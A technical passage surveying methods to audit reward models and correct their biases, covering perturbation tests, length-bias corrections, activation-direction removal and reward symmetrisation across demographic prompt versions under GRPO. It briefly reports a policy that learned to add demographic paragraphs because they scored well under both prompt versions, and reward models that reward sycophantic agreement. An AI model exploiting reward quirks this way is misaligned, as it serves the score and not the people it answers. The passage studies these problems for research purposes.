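An audit can also keep the reward model fixed and change its input. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests ten kinds of alteration, including both noise in the user's prompt and changes in the style of the response. For each pair of responses, it computes the reward model's confidence in the preferred one, $\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$, before and after the alteration. The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops.

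The significance test repeatedly flips the signs of randomly chosen drops and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the real one. It also corrects for running many tests. A reward model fails if the drop is both statistically significant and larger than a margin the user chooses. This can reveal a weakness before any ranking changes, for example when confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

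Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the confidence, so the test correctly ignores a typo that lowers them all equally. Rescaling the rewards generally does affect the test. If an alteration halves a gap of 2, confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73, but if all rewards are ten times as large, confidence stays above 0.9999. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of scale when the gaps are small, but not when they are large enough for confidence to be close to 1. A team that compares an old and a new reward model this way should therefore put both on the same scale first.

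### Correcting a known bias

Many reward models favour longer responses, and a common correction estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the result. If the estimate pools all prompts, prompt offsets can appear as a length bias. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words that both score 0, and another has responses of 500 and 600 words that both score 4. Length has no effect on reward within either prompt, but a linear fit to the pooled data gives a slope of 0.0094 per word. Subtracting this trend lowers the longer response's reward by 0.94 relative to the shorter one's for each prompt, so fine-tuning at $\beta$ = 1 multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by 0.39. Centring the rewards and lengths within each prompt before the fit avoids this error.

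Lamparth and colleagues found such a failure in a correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. Across five reward models, the correction cut the average absolute pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But within prompts, the four newer models favoured shorter responses on a set of general requests after the correction. In three of them, this preference was stronger than the original length preference had been in either direction. With one of the models, accuracy in best-of-$n$ sampling on school maths problems fell by 3.6 percentage points.

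In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) instead remove the bias inside the reward model. They take pairs of correct answers to the same question, one short and one long, and average the differences in the network's internal activations to get a direction. They then remove the activations' component along this direction before the network computes the reward. Anything the two answers to a question have in common cancels in the difference, so the direction doesn't depend on prompt offsets.

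With 64 responses per prompt, this reduced the average within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04 on general requests, again ignoring signs. Length-controlled win rates improved for four of the five reward models. On school maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method worked less well for sycophancy, where it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without other losses, such as less agreement with their correct answers.

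Fein and colleagues also report that their corrections generally narrowed the gap between the average rewards of good and bad responses. This is partly a change of scale, which would strengthen the KL penalty relative to the reward if $\beta$ stayed the same. A team that adopts such a correction should expect a slope below 1 and residuals related to length, and should adjust $\beta$ before judging the correction itself.

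### Making rewards symmetric across prompts

Demir and colleagues want a model to answer equally well whichever race or gender a prompt mentions, so they combine rewards from two versions of a prompt. Their simplest method, *reward symmetrisation*, scores each response under both versions, swapping demographic words where necessary, and averages the two rewards. GRPO cancels an offset on either version, because it adds the same amount to every response's average, but it does not cancel the effect of multiplying only one version's rewards by a constant, which changes how much that version influences the average.

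Their second method penalises the squared difference between the average rewards on the two versions, so reward offsets that differ between the versions change the penalty. The third avoids this by scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt.

Both penalties still depend on scale. The ordinary GRPO reward is standardised, but the added correction is the product of two differences in raw rewards. Doubling every reward therefore leaves the GRPO part unchanged but makes the correction four times as strong, which alters the result.

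In training runs of 1,000 steps with a model of 4 billion parameters, ordinary GRPO made the answers more dependent on race and gender than at the start. Language models that judged the answers rated ordinary GRPO worst on substance, tone, assumed ability and irrelevant comments about demographics. The third method had the highest overall score and about the same reward on other prompts. Symmetrisation reduced stereotypes but led the model to add paragraphs about demographics, possibly because such paragraphs score well under both versions. None of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it was before reinforcement learning.
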